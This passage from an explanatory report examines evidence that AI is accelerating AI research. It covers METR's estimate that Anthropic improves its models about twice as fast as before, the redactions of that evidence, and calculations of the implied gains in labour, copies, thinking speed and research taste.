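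Experiments also give less certain answers than mathematical proofs. A training method may look good because of a lucky run, or may work only in small models. AI researchers also have to decide which question is worth the compute, whereas a famous conjecture is already a precise question.

Ability carries over unevenly even between two fields with checkable answers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

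Parts of AI research resemble mathematics. Within minutes, an agent can measure whether new code runs faster on a chip or whether a small model trains in fewer steps. If a company can break its larger problems into tests like these, mathematical talent and huge numbers of attempts could bring large gains. Josephson's and Ho's doubts about small experiments therefore matter for research taste as well as compute.

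### Anthropic's doubled pace

Tests on separate tasks may miss what matters most inside a company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are also getting harder to measure. Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve and estimate from that how much AI contributed.

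METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

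The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose before:

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower estimate when all developers are included. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. With any such index, it is also uncertain whether a doubled slope means doubled progress, because a point at the top of the scale may not represent as much improvement as a point lower down.

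Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

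Other documents give the estimate some support. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. These checks rely on Anthropic's data too, so they aren't independent replications.

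METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

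Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI is helping researchers. Growth in compute contributes part of overall progress, so software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Improvements have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

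The staff reports are weak confirmation, because developers badly misjudged their own speed in METR's earlier trial. The calculation is also sensitive to METR's measurement. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and software normally provides half of it, software is improving 1.8 times as fast. The labour gain is then only a little over threefold, before allowing for improvements becoming harder to make.

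METR's result doesn't settle the dispute over experiment compute either. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, making software progress two to three times as fast would require about 5 to 22 times as much labour. Cotra's calculation requires less, but both are compatible with the observed pace. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra argues that a tenfold gain in labour is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, rather than a team of ten. This is a sensible way to express the size of the gain, but it doesn't show that faster thinking caused it. New models usually change several things together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes Fable 5.2 as cheaper than Fable 5.1, up to 30% faster and better at difficult tasks. A company that adopts such a model can run more copies, gets each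 answer sooner and may get better ideas.

METR measured the combined effect of the three factors, and very different changes in them could have produced it. The table shows how much each factor would have to change for AI to make software progress 2.5 times as fast through that factor alone. It uses Davidson and Houlden's exponents for copies and thinking speed, and the AI Futures Model's assumption that research effort rises in proportion to taste. The last column shows the total change needed to multiply the speed of progress by 2.5 again, to 6.25 times, without accounting for improvements getting harder to find.

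| Only cause | Change needed for 2.5 times the pace | Change needed for 6.25 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | 21 times as many | 450 times as many |
| Faster thinking | 6.3 times as fast | 39 times as fast |
| Better research taste | 2.5 times as good | 6.3 times as good |

On the AI Futures Model's scale, the first step corresponds to an improvement in taste of about two standard deviations, and both steps together to about four. If Anthropic's gain came mostly from copies, repeating it would require multiplying the number of copies by about 21 again. If it came from taste, the company would need to improve its AI's taste by another two standard deviations, which might bring the AI close to or beyond the level of the best human researchers.
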